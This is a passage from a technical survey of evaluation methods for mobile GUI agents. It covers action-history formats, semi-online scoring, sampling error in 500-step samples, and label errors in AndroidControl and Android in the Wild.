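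The OS-Atlas paper classifies those examples as instruction grounding data, in which each screenshot comes with an instruction and the location of its target. AndroidControl's training set has roughly 75,000 steps, so about 45,000 are clicks if the share is 60%, as in the test set. The model's training data therefore probably included nearly every click in AndroidControl's training set, most likely with the annotators' low-level instructions.

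Wu and colleagues acknowledge using the screenshots but still call the benchmark out of distribution because its test set contains splits with unfamiliar apps, tasks and categories. But 721 of the 1,543 test episodes belong to the in-domain split, which comes from the same pool as the training episodes, so a score over the whole test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar apps.

The effect should be largest on AndroidControl-Low, where the instructions are the same kind that the model practised on. OS-Atlas-7B's lead over GPT-4o in Grounding was largest there, at 35 points, compared with 24 on AndroidControl-High and 26 on GUI Odyssey. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on 13 million screen elements should do especially well whenever the instruction describes the target. GUI Odyssey is the cleaner zero-shot test of the two phone benchmarks, because it isn't among OS-Atlas's listed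 grounding data. OS-Atlas-7B's step SR on GUI Odyssey was 27.0%.

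## What the model is told about its earlier actions

An agent often can't tell from the current screen how much of a task it has completed. One AndroidWorld task is to copy the transactions from a receipt in a gallery app into a file in a note-taking app. When the agent reaches the empty file, the receipt is no longer visible. A list of earlier taps would show that the agent had opened the receipt, but not the date, item or price. The agent needs the old screenshot or notes it made at the time to fill those in. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows its model completing this task in 12 steps without losing the details.

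Offline tests differ in how much of the action history they give the model, and some give none. Li and colleagues list the earlier actions as text, each with its outcome, such as a click on "Search" followed by the word "successful". They name the target by its label because the model sees only the current screen, where coordinates from an older screen could point to something else. Other teams give coordinates or describe each step in a sentence. GUI Odyssey's OdysseyAgent also receives earlier screenshots, and UI-S1 adds the reasoning the model wrote at each step. *GUI-Rise* (2025) condenses the history into a summary.

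### How much history helps

In *GUI Odyssey*, Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of their model on the benchmark's four test splits. The table gives the Action Matching Score (AMS) for each split, the average AMS, and the average offline episode success, which is the share of episodes in which every step matched.

| History | Random | Unseen tasks | Unseen device | Unseen apps | Average AMS | Offline episode success |
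|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.81 | 46.22 | 55.23 | 51.48 | 53.68 | 1.24% |
| Actions | 72.81 | 52.33 | 65.71 | 61.72 | 63.14 | 4.23% |
| Actions and screenshots | 74.25 | 55.76 | 68.23 | 62.64 | 65.22 | 5.23% |

The list of actions raised the average AMS by 9.5 points, and the screenshots added another 2.1. Screenshots helped most on unseen tasks, where the list of actions had helped least. Even with both, the model matched every step in only 0.30% of the unseen-task episodes.

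Adding more screenshots had mixed results. Lu, Shao and colleagues tried two, four, six and eight earlier screenshots. On the random split, AMS was highest with two (75.25) and lowest with four (74.25). Four did best on the unseen device and beat both two and eight on unseen apps. The score rose steadily only on unseen tasks, from 54.13 with two screenshots to 56.42 with eight. Most of these differences are a point or two, so another training run might change the order.

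### The wording of earlier actions

Huang and colleagues noticed that developers testing on AndroidControl-High describe earlier actions to the model in different ways. Aguvis seems to use the actions themselves, such as "click" and "type", while OS-Atlas uses the annotators' low-level instructions. Huang and colleagues trained a version of ScaleTrack on each format and tested both versions on both formats. The table shows the step success rate (step SR).

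| | Tested with actions | Tested with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with actions | 77.4% | 68.3% |
| Trained with instructions | 66.7% | 76.1% |

Either format works about equally well if the model was trained on it. Switching to the other format at test time lowers the score by about nine points, which is more than the gap between most of the leading models on this benchmark. Such a mismatch might explain why another team measured a lower score for Aguvis-7B on AndroidControl-High than its developers did.

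Using low-level instructions as history can also reveal the answer to the next step, because some instructions cover more than one action. If an annotator wrote "tap the search bar and type pizza", the history after the tap would already contain the text the model has to type next.

### The annotator's history

In a standard offline test, the earlier actions are the annotator's. They contain very few mistakes, because annotators for both AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey were told to avoid unnecessary actions, and GUI Odyssey's developers also removed episodes whose actions didn't complete the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier actions in their data were "most likely successful". They note that an action on a real system can fail because the screen is out of sync or the model chose a target the system can't find.

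In the alarm task from the first section, the model taps the Timer tab at step two instead of the plus button. At step three, its input lists the correct actions for the first two steps, opening the Clock app and tapping the plus button, both marked as successful. The screenshot matches that history, so nothing in the input reveals the mistake. A model that could never find the plus button by itself would still score four out of five on this task.

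Lu, Ye and colleagues write the two kinds of history as

$$H_t^{\text{recorded}} = \big((S_1^*, a_1^*), \dots, (S_{t-1}^*, a_{t-1}^*)\big)$$

$$H_t^{\text{own}} = \big((S_1, a_1, r_1), \dots, (S_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

where $S$ is a screen, $a$ an action and $r$ the model's reasoning, and the stars mark what the annotator saw and did. An agent on a live phone always works from the second kind. The recorded history contains none of the agent's mistakes, which makes an offline test easier. But it also contains none of the agent's reasoning, which can make the test harder for a model that normally relies on its own notes.

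### Keeping the model's own correct steps

Qu and colleagues measured the effect of the missing reasoning with what they call semi-online evaluation. If the model's action matches the recording, its own action and reasoning go into the history for the next step; otherwise, the recorded action does. The history therefore still contains none of the model's mistakes, and the next screen always comes from the recording.

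All eight models tested had higher average scores across five benchmarks this way. The gains ranged from 0.05 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.66 for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which moved from sixth place to fourth. So the choice of history can change a ranking even when the screens and scoring rule stay the same.

The effects on single steps were much larger than the averages. Qu and colleagues collected 512 answers per step from each of three models and compared the two kinds of history. For GUI-Owl-7B, the chance of a correct answer rose by an average of 45 percentage points on the steps that improved and fell by an average of 39 points on those that got worse. The improvements were mostly on steps where the model had been inconsistent. In a further test, the same model did better when the history contained more of its own earlier steps, especially recent ones.

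Across six models, semi-online scores also tracked success on AndroidWorld more closely than ordinary offline scores did. Qu and colleagues don't regard them as a substitute for a live test, since the model still can't leave the recorded path.

### Stopping at the first mistake

UI-S1's metric, Semi-Online Performance (SOP), uses AndroidControl's test episodes and keeps the model's own actions and reasoning in the history. The test ends at the first action that doesn't match the recording. If $s_i$ is the number of steps the model completed in episode $i$ and $t_i$ is the recorded length, the two main scores are

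$$\text{Progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{t_i} \qquad \text{Task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_i]$$

and the overall SOP score is their average. In the alarm task, the model gets one step right before the mistake, so its progress is 20%, compared with a step score of 80% in the standard test. UI-TARS-7B, which has a step SR of 72.5% on AndroidControl-High, reaches 28.1% progress and 14.0% task success.

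Lu, Ye and colleagues compared SOP with live success on AndroidWorld and report an $R^2$ of 0.934, meaning that a linear fit to the SOP scores accounts for 93.4% of the variation in live success. $R^2$ was 0.470 for AndroidControl-High and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey. For example, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored slightly higher than UI-S1-7B on AndroidControl-High (69.2% against 68.2%) but completed 16.4% of the live tasks, compared with 34.0% for UI-S1-7B. Their SOP progress scores, 17.1% and 32.4%, were in the same order as their live results.

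The 0.934 depends heavily on which models are included. *UI-S1* reports all three offline scores and a live score for nine models. Linear fits to these nine give an $R^2$ of about 0.71 for SOP, 0.50 for AndroidControl-High and 0.27 for GUI Odyssey. SOP is still the best predictor, but by a smaller margin, and five of the nine models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored almost the same on SOP (13.6 and 14.0), but their live success rates were 22.0% and 31.5%.

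Lu, Ye and colleagues credit the closer match to the model's own history. However, SOP also changes the scoring, because after one mistake the model gets no points for later steps. Since the test stops at the first mismatch, all the earlier actions in the history are correct, so it differs from a recorded history mainly in the reasoning. Separating the two effects would require also scoring models up to their first mistake with the recorded history.

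The paper's training experiments give more direct evidence that history matters, though they also changed the reward. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B by trial and error with the recorded history raised its step SR on AndroidControl-High from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success rate only from 14.9% to 15.7%. Training it with its own history raised the two scores to 66.8% and 30.4%. The second method also rewarded an action for the correct steps that followed it, and in a separate comparison, removing that reward lowered SOP progress from 27.9% to 22.2%.

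When the model made a mistake during this training, the program could insert the recorded action and continue. The final model completed 34.0% of the live tasks when the inserted actions had no reasoning attached, and 24.6% when they came with reasoning written by another model. A more detailed history therefore isn't necessarily better if another model wrote the reasoning in it.

Stopping at the first mismatch is also harsher than real use, where an agent can go back or try again. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models did better on live Chinese apps than in offline tests, and attributes this to the freedom to explore and recover from errors.

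### Letting the model try again

*Don't Act Blindly* introduces VeriGUI, a model that predicts what each action will do and then checks the next screen to see whether it happened. To test this ability offline, Zhang and colleagues built a simulation from AndroidControl's recordings:

$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{the next recorded screen} & \text{if the action matches the recorded one} \\ S_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

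A correct action moves the task forward. A wrong one leaves the screen unchanged but stays in the history. The model can take twice as many actions as the recording has steps, so it gets ten actions for the five-step alarm task. If it tapped the Timer tab by mistake, it would see the list of alarms again and could still tap the plus button. If it made no more mistakes, it would finish in six actions.

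The table compares what the model would see on its third attempt in each kind of test.

| Test | Earlier actions | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard offline test | Opened Clock, tapped the plus button | Clock face |
| Qu and colleagues' semi-online test | The same, with the model's own reasoning for opening Clock | Clock face |
| SOP | None: the test has ended | None |
| VeriGUI's simulation | Opened Clock, tapped the Timer tab | List of alarms |
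| Live phone | Opened Clock, tapped the Timer tab | Timer keypad |

Allowing second attempts raised success rates by a few points. In the next table, the first score column counts only episodes without a mistake, and the second also counts episodes with mistakes that the model still finished within the step limit. The live scores come from Zhang and colleagues' own AndroidWorld tests.

| Model | No mistakes | Second attempts allowed | AndroidWorld |
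|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.2% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 10.0% | 13.3% | – |
| UI-S1-7B | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 16.7% | 23.5% | 25.1% |

OS-Atlas-7B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed no episodes. The small differences in the table may not mean much. Seven of the ten simulated scores are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that many come from about 30 episodes, although the paper describes a test set of 2,500. If so, a difference of 3.3 points represents one episode.

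A separate test showed each model an unchanged screen after a failed action. OS-Atlas-7B repeated the failed action in 43.3% of cases and chose the recorded correction in 10.7%. UI-TARS-7B repeated it least often among the open models (13.4%), while VeriGUI-7B chose the recorded correction most often (52.5%). GPT-5.1 repeated the action in only 11.0% of cases but chose the recorded correction in 21.9%. The test accepts only one correction, so some of GPT-5.1's other answers may have been reasonable.

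### Do mistakes leave the screen unchanged?

Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption with a study of 1,265 task runs, in which 72.3% of failures were timeouts after repeated ineffective actions. That figure describes how failed runs ended, not how often a wrong action leaves the screen unchanged. An agent could easily have reached the wrong screen before it got stuck there.

The paper's list of typical errors also counts against the assumption. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial mistakes for training, in proportions meant to reflect real ones. Of these, 10% were taps on empty areas and 15% were waits at the wrong moment, both of which would usually leave the screen unchanged. But 20% were actions on the wrong element, which would often open something, and 25% were the wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a tap, which can bring up a menu.

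On a live phone, the agent would have to notice that it was on the wrong screen and navigate back. *GUI-Libra* points out that a small early mistake can lead to screens that the recordings barely cover. A wrong tap might also send a message or delete a file. In the simulation, any mistake uses up one attempt, and the unchanged screen is a clear sign that something went wrong.

The simulation can also be too strict. If the model taps a keyboard icon to type the alarm time, the simulation shows the same clock face again, so a model that checks the results of its actions would treat a valid tap as a failure.

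VeriGUI-3B ties with UI-S1-7B in the simulation but completes 12.6% of the tasks on the live AndroidWorld benchmark, compared with 22.7% for UI-S1-7B. It also beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the simulation but loses to it on AndroidWorld. This is probably because VeriGUI's training included many unchanged screens after failed actions, the same kind of mistake the simulation tests. The training did help on live phones, since VeriGUI-3B completed about twice as many tasks as the model it was built from (6.1%), but the simulation exaggerates its advantage over other models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out unintended navigation, partial screen changes and crashes.

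*ElderBench* avoids the assumption for some actions by using a graph of several recorded routes. The agent's own actions must lead through the graph to the final screen, and the agent must then declare the task finished. An action off the main route can lead to a new screen only if an annotator took it.

### What a paper has to report

Two scores can be compared only if both papers state whose actions are in the history and what happens after a mismatch. The test may insert the recorded action, stop, or let the model try again. If it lets the model try again, the step limit also matters. Both papers also need to describe the history's format, including how earlier actions are written, how many screenshots are included, and whether outcomes or reasoning are added. Since an unfamiliar format lowered ScaleTrack's score by about nine points, it also helps to know whether each model was trained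 on the format used in the test.

Zhang and colleagues found that step SR was about 5 to 8 points lower on first steps than on all steps, and they attribute this to the lack of history at the first step. But the type of action could explain the difference on its own, because many AndroidControl episodes begin by opening an app, a step that the models in this test almost always got wrong.

Papers that describe the history in the same way can still report different scores. *UI-S1* and *Don't Act Blindly* both measure progress up to the first mistake on AndroidControl, with the model's own actions in the history. For UI-TARS-7B, *UI-S1* reports 28.1% and *Don't Act Blindly* reports 14.7%. Their step scores for the model also differ widely, so something other than the history probably causes the gap.

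## Scores from samples of 500

Two papers can use the same scoring rules and history format but report different scores because they tested on different steps. Running a large commercial model on a whole test set is expensive, so researchers often test on a random sample. Many of these samples contain either 500 single steps or 500 whole episodes. On GUI Odyssey, a sample of 500 episodes contains about 15 times as many steps as a sample of 500 steps.

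### Steps and episodes

AndroidControl's sample, Random-500, has 500 single steps from the full test set, with a similar mix of the four test splits. Li and colleagues used it to save money when testing models they hadn't fine-tuned.

Lu and colleagues also had a limited budget, so they tested closed commercial models on 500 "instances" from each GUI Odyssey split. An instance is evidently a single step, because the scores on the three out-of-domain splits are multiples of 0.2%, or one in 500. They didn't calculate offline episode success for these models, citing "the potential for significant bias". Scattered single steps would hardly ever make up a complete episode anyway.

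Later evaluations of GUI Odyssey often use 500 whole episodes, or about 7,700 steps at an average of 15.4 per episode. Huang and colleagues and *SE-GA* both describe drawing 500 episodes at random and cite *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for the practice. Neither describes reusing a published list of episodes, so they probably drew different ones.

A paper may cite an earlier one for its sample but use a different sample. Huang and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues for their AndroidControl sample, but they use 800 steps, all from out-of-domain data, while Random-500 includes in-domain steps.

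Some papers use other sample sizes. *FedGUI* (2026) takes 100 test episodes from each of its source datasets, including GUI Odyssey. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of 2,000 randomly chosen steps from each of AndroidControl-High, AndroidControl-Low and GUI Odyssey.

### The error in a 500-step score

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one random sample to another. For $n$ independent steps and a true score of $p$, it is

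$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 65% on 500 steps, the standard error is 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 4.2 points, either way, from 60.8% to 69.2%. Halving that margin requires four times as many steps.

Li and colleagues checked Random-500 against the full test set with two models. The last column below adds the standard error for 500 steps.

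| Model | Instructions | Random-500 | Full test set | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2L, zero-shot | High-level | 35.2% | 35.0% | +0.2 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2L, zero-shot | Low-level | 43.0% | 42.7% | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | High-level | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | Low-level | 82.2% | 80.0% | +2.2 | 1.8 |

The fine-tuned model's differences are about one standard error, which is normal for a sample of this size. The near-perfect agreement for the zero-shot model is partly luck. Li and colleagues call the sample accurate enough because the fine-tuned model beats the others by far more than 2.2 points. That is reasonable for their comparison, but the sample isn't suitable for ranking models with similar scores.

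The AndroidControl paper's main comparison uses only the in-domain part of Random-500. There, a model trained on 10,000 episodes had a low-level score of 85.7%, and one trained on all 13,604 scored 81.8%. Most of the low-level percentages in that comparison fit a total of 231 steps, so the lead would be nine steps. On the full in-domain split, the ranking reversed, with the first model scoring 78.7% and the second 80.7%.

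### Why steps in an episode aren't independent

The formula above treats steps as independent, which is nearly true when 500 steps are scattered over 1,543 episodes but not when whole episodes are sampled. All the steps in an episode share an instruction and often an app, so a model that misinterprets the goal or can't recognize the app's icons may fail several of them. Fifteen steps from one episode therefore provide less information than 15 steps from different episodes.

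On GUI Odyssey's random split, OdysseyAgent matched 74.25% of steps. If its successes were independent, it would match every step in only about 1% of 15-step episodes. It matched every step in 8.83% of all episodes in the split. Short episodes account for some of the difference, but successes also seem to cluster within episodes.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

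$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two steps in the same episode. None of these papers reports $\rho$, so the calculation below assumes 0.1. This is plausible because it implies, under a standard model of correlated successes (the beta-binomial), that OdysseyAgent would complete about 7.5% of 15-step episodes.

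With 15.4 steps per episode, the design effect is $1 + 14.4 \times 0.1 = 2.44$. The 7,700 steps are then worth about 3,160 independent ones:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{7{,}700} \times 2.44} \approx 0.0085$$

The standard error is 0.85 points, but would be 0.54 if the steps were independent. The next table gives the 95% margins for a score of 65%, assuming that individually sampled steps are independent.

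| Sample | Steps | Assumed correlation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 single steps | 500 | – | ±4.2 points |
| 800 single steps | 800 | – | ±3.3 points |
| 2,000 single steps | 2,000 | – | ±2.1 points |
| 100 GUI Odyssey episodes | 1,540 | 0.1 | ±3.7 points |
| 500 GUI Odyssey episodes | 7,700 | 0.05 | ±1.4 points |
| 500 GUI Odyssey episodes | 7,700 | 0.1 | ±1.7 points |
| 500 GUI Odyssey episodes | 7,700 | 0.2 | ±2.1 points |

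If the correlation were 0.2, the 500 episodes would give a step score no more precise than 2,000 single steps would. For a fixed number of model calls, the step score is therefore more precise when the calls are spread over many episodes. Measuring episode success or giving the model its own history still requires whole episodes.

### Leads of one or two points

A lead is less certain than either of the scores behind it, because both contain error. For two models tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

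$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

The difference between two scores near 65% on separate samples of 500 steps has a standard error of 3.0 points, so a lead needs to be about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. With separate samples of 500 GUI Odyssey episodes and a correlation of 0.1 between steps in the same episode, a lead of about 2.4 points would be enough.

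*SE-GA* reports 75.8% on AndroidControl-High for its 7-billion-parameter model, 1.1 points more than UI-TARS-72B, whose score it takes from an earlier paper. Both models may have been tested on the full out-of-domain set of about 4,500 recorded steps. Even then, assuming a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, as large as the lead. Another table in *SE-GA* lists the same model at 73.8%, which would put it behind UI-TARS-72B.

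Training ScaleTrack-7B to identify earlier actions raised its score on AndroidControl-High by 1.8 points and on GUI Odyssey by 0.7. The first gain is 14 of the 800 sampled steps. The second is smaller than the standard error of either GUI Odyssey score under the same assumed correlation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training helped. It may have, but neither gain is large enough to establish this without a comparison of the two versions on each step.

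### Testing both models on the same steps

When two models answer the same questions, an easy sample raises both scores, so it affects the difference between them less than it affects either score.

On the in-domain, low-level steps of the Random-500 sample, eight of the nine fine-tuned versions of PaLM 2S scored 1.1 to 7.0 points higher than on the full split, and the ninth scored the same. Comparing one model's score on the sample with another's on the full split would therefore have given the first model an unfair advantage.

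A paired comparison looks only at the steps where one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 steps with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 25 |
| A wrong | 15 | 150 |

Model A scores 67% and B scores 65%. The 460 steps where both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. If $b$ is the number of steps that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, then

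$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.013$$

The standard error of A's two-point lead is 1.3 points, less than half the 3.0 points for separate samples. The lead is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.5 points. If the same proportions held on 2,000 steps, the interval would be 0.8 to 3.2, and A would be clearly ahead on steps of this kind.

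This calculation needs the number of disagreements, which a table of overall scores doesn't provide. ScaleTrack's 14-step gain on AndroidControl-High would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two versions disagreed on no more than about 51 of the 800 steps, and separately trained versions could easily disagree on more.

Fan and colleagues account for both pairing and clustering. In their method, Bel, an agent proposes several actions at each step and a second model chooses among them. They compare Bel with the agent's first choice and with other selection methods on the same steps and proposals.

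Each interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval. Drawing whole tasks keeps related steps together, so the method needs no assumed value for $\rho$. Bel raised the average step success of GUI-R1-3B, a small GUI agent, from 60.7% to 65.4% over six test sets, and the interval for the gain excluded zero.

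### Small groups within a test

A large benchmark can still contain very small groups. ScreenSpot has about 140 desktop icons, so each one is worth 0.7 points of the desktop icon score. If a model finds 95% of them, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points. A range calculated from the standard error is unreliable near 100%. The Wilson interval works better there, and it gives a range from about 90% to 97.6%.

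Huang and colleagues highlight ScaleTrack's lead of 8.6 points, or 12 icons, over Aguvis-7B on desktop icons. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points, so chance could explain the lead. A paired test might give a clearer answer, since both models answered the same questions. *SE-GA* beats ScaleTrack in the same column by 76.4% to 75.7%, a difference of one icon.

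Splitting Random-500 by app also creates small groups. The high-level scores for Google's apps are consistent with a total of 103 steps, which leaves 397 for other apps. With 103 steps, the fine-tuned model's score of 82.5% in Google's apps has a standard error of 3.7 points. That score is nearly 24 points higher than its score in other apps, a gap far too large to be chance, but the low-level gap of 1.8 points could easily be noise.

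Long presses are the smallest group in Li and colleagues' results. With high-level instructions, the model chose the right action type for 71.4% of them, which is consistent with five out of seven.

### A different mix of steps

Sampling more steps reduces random error but doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of splits. With high-level instructions, the fine-tuned PaLM 2S did much worse on AndroidControl's three unseen splits than on the in-domain split. A sample drawn only from the unseen splits would put its score about six points below the 64.8% it got on the full test set. A model that hadn't trained on AndroidControl might not show this gap.

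The mix of actions affects scores as much. The fine-tuned model usually got AndroidControl's added "terminate" steps wrong, and leaving them out would raise its high-level score from 64.8% to about 71%. Fan and colleagues count only steps whose recorded action has a click target or an argument, which excludes going back, waiting and finishing. Their scores therefore cover a different set of actions from Li and colleagues' scores.

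A sample of 500 GUI Odyssey episodes can come from any of the four test splits or from the whole dataset. OdysseyAgent did much worse on unseen tasks, so this choice can affect a score far more than sampling error does. *SE-GA*'s training data includes GUI Odyssey recordings, so its 500 test episodes are a fair test only if they exclude the recordings it trained on.

Even with a fixed sample, the weighting of task types can decide which model comes first. On GUI Odyssey's random split, Lu and colleagues report 20.39 for GPT-4o and 18.76 for GPT-4V, each an unweighted average of scores on six task types. GPT-4o was behind on four of the six. It led overall because of social sharing and especially shopping, where it scored 31.91 against 19.15. The shopping percentages fit a group of 47 steps, with 15 right for GPT-4o and nine for GPT-4V, yet that group has a sixth of the weight in the overall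 score. If every step counted equally, the two models would probably score about the same.

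## Wrong labels and other valid actions: AndroidControl-Curated and MobiBench

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Some recorded actions are wrong. Others are right, but the scoring program rejects alternatives that would work just as well. A wrong label penalises a model for choosing the right action and rewards it for repeating the annotator's mistake. A missing alternative can only lower a model's score, because it never causes a wrong action to be marked correct.

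Android in the Wild has both wrong labels and steps where more than one action is valid. In *AMEX*, Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) show an example where the task is to search for a Lenovo ThinkPad on Target's website, and the recorded action wrongly declares the task complete. In another task, finding the capital of Spain, their agent and the annotator clicked different elements, and human checkers accepted both clicks.

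### A human check of Android in the Wild

Chai and colleagues built AMEX, a phone dataset with about 3,000 tasks. While testing their agent, SphAgent, on Android in the Wild, they came to doubt that benchmark's labels and hired people to check about 5% of the test set. Some were episodes where SphAgent had matched few of the recorded actions (about 66%), and the rest were drawn at random from the remaining episodes. The checkers discarded repeated screenshots, then judged both the recorded action and SphAgent's action at each step.

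| Episodes | Recorded actions judged correct | SphAgent's actions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement with the recordings | 81.25% | 86.43% |
| Random draw from the rest | 93.43% | 93.95% |

So about 19% of the labels were wrong in the low-agreement episodes and 7% in the others. In the low-agreement episodes, human checkers accepted the agent's actions about 20 percentage points more often than automatic matching did. Wrong labels could only just account for that gap even if the agent had acted correctly at every mislabeled step, so valid alternative actions probably contributed. The checkers worked for the team that built the agent, so its small lead over the annotators is weak evidence that it outperformed them.

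Annotators' habits also determine which of several valid actions is recorded as the correct answer. According to Chai and colleagues, Android in the Wild's annotators tended to search for an app, while AMEX's preferred to find it in the app library. SphAgent scored 69.3% on AMEX after training on AMEX's recordings, but 45.6% after training on Android in the Wild. Habits account for only part of that difference, because AMEX also uses newer versions of the apps.

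### How AndroidControl-Curated corrects the labels

Leung and colleagues at BMW ArcherMind Information Technology began to suspect that AndroidControl was flawed when training on more of its data sometimes made their models worse. They released a corrected version, AndroidControl-Curated, in October 2025.

They first replaced point matching with boxes. They then ran three models on the benchmark: Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general-purpose model, and the smaller GUI agents InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1. If $S_k(T)$ is 1 when model $k$ passes sample $T$ and 0 when it fails, the samples they flagged for review were

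$$\{\,T : S_1(T) + S_2(T) + S_3(T) = 0\,\}$$

Leung and colleagues reasoned that when three strong models all fail, the question itself may be at fault. A language model reviewed each flagged sample together with the failed attempts, identified the fault, and proposed a new instruction or a new answer. Human reviewers then checked a random sample of the proposals. Leung and colleagues call this sample large but don't report its size or how many proposals the reviewers rejected.

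The table gives one of their examples for each fault.

| Fault | Original | Correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recorded action | Literature results are already on the screen in Artsy, an art app, but the recorded action is a swipe to the left | Click one of the results | 37.63% |
| Unclear task | The goal is to get inspiration from one artist's literature artwork on DeviantArt, and the recorded action is a click on the search section | The instruction now tells the model to explore the app's Daily Deviations section | 24.13% |
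| Several valid actions | The goal is to find a venison goulash recipe, and the recorded action is typing | A click on the search bar also counts | 8.12% |

The DeviantArt correction makes the task easier as well as clearer, because the new instruction names the part of the app to visit, which the model previously had to work out. Some of the improvement on samples like this one therefore comes from easier instructions rather than more accurate labels.

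The goulash correction depends on how the test treats typing. Li and colleagues merge tapping a text field and typing into one action, so a model that taps the field first fails, even though the tap is a sensible start. In the unmerged recordings, the annotator may already have tapped the field, in which case a second tap would achieve nothing.

The version of AndroidControl with low-level instructions has another fault. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) reports that annotators sometimes reused the previous step's instruction when they were only waiting for the screen to change. A model might then receive "tap Save" twice, and the second time it would be marked correct only if it ignored the instruction and waited.

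### Is 30% of AndroidControl faulty, or 70%?

Leung and colleagues give two very different figures for the share of AndroidControl with faults. They put it at about 30% in their introduction. They later write that the three faults affect over 70% of the samples, although the shares in the table add up to 69.88%.

The larger figure can't describe the whole benchmark. A sample could be flagged only if Qwen3-VL-235B failed it, and with box scoring that model failed 28.3% of the hard set, which gives models only the high-level instruction. The percentages in the table make more sense as shares of the flagged samples. The faulty ones would then make up at most

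$$0.6988 \times 28.3\% \approx 19.8\%$$

of the hard set. By the same calculation, at most 10.6% of the samples had a recorded action that the review judged wrong, which is in the same range as the 7% to 19% that Chai and colleagues found in Android in the Wild.

At most 2.3% of the hard set would have a correction for several valid actions. That is far too low an estimate of how often alternatives exist, because when two actions would work, at least one of the three models will often pick the annotator's, and the sample then never reaches the reviewer. Another model that picks the other action is still marked wrong.

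### How much the scores rose

Leung and colleagues tested five models on the hard set at each stage. Magma-R1 is their own model.

| Model | Point matching | Boxes | Boxes and corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |

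Box scoring raised the four smaller models' scores by 6.9 to 11.5 points, which shows how much a click rule can matter. AndroidControl used boxes from the start, so the gain comes from correcting later evaluation code, not the benchmark. That code must have allowed some distance between the predicted and labeled points, because the models' Grounding scores under point matching ranged from 57% to 78%, and they could hardly have hit the exact pixel that often.

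Most of Qwen3-VL-235B's 10.5-point gain at this stage can't come from the boxes. Its Type score rose from 67.3% to 82.9%, and a new rule for where a click has to land can't change whether the model output a click. Its Grounding score rose by only 1.6 points, and clicks make up about 60% of AndroidControl's steps, so better Grounding added less than one point to the total. Something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps how the program parsed Qwen's answers or which action types it treated as equivalent. The other models' Type scores rose by 2.1 points or less, so their results are better evidence of the boxes' effect.

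The corrected labels then added 3.1 to 6.2 points. This stage could hardly have lowered the scores of the models that did the flagging, because they had failed every sample considered for revision. The language model was also given their failed attempts before it proposed a new answer, which may have biased some of the new labels towards those attempts.

If any of the three models matched a wrong label, that label stayed in the benchmark, and models still get credit for matching it. Such labels probably exist, because Chai and colleagues found that about 7% of the recorded actions were wrong even outside the episodes where their agent disagreed most with the recordings. Reviewing a random sample of all steps, including those the models passed, would find errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them. The corrections to ScreenSpot also started from mistakes made by the correcting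 team's own model.

The gains were small compared with the number of revisions. If Leung and colleagues revised 19.8% of the hard set, Qwen3-VL-235B's gain of 4.8 points means it still failed about three-quarters of the revised samples. Those samples may be hard for reasons unrelated to the labels, or some of the new labels may also be wrong.

### InfiGUI-R1 and Magma-R1 change places

InfiGUI-R1 beat Magma-R1 by 1.4 points under point matching, but Magma-R1 led by 1.5 points with boxes and by 4.6 with the corrected labels. Switching to boxes was therefore enough to reverse the order. The two models had almost the same Grounding score under point matching (57.0% and 58.2%), but with boxes InfiGUI-R1 rose to 69.5% and Magma-R1 to 77.1%. Magma-R1 evidently hit the right element more often than InfiGUI-R1, but at points further from the annotator's.

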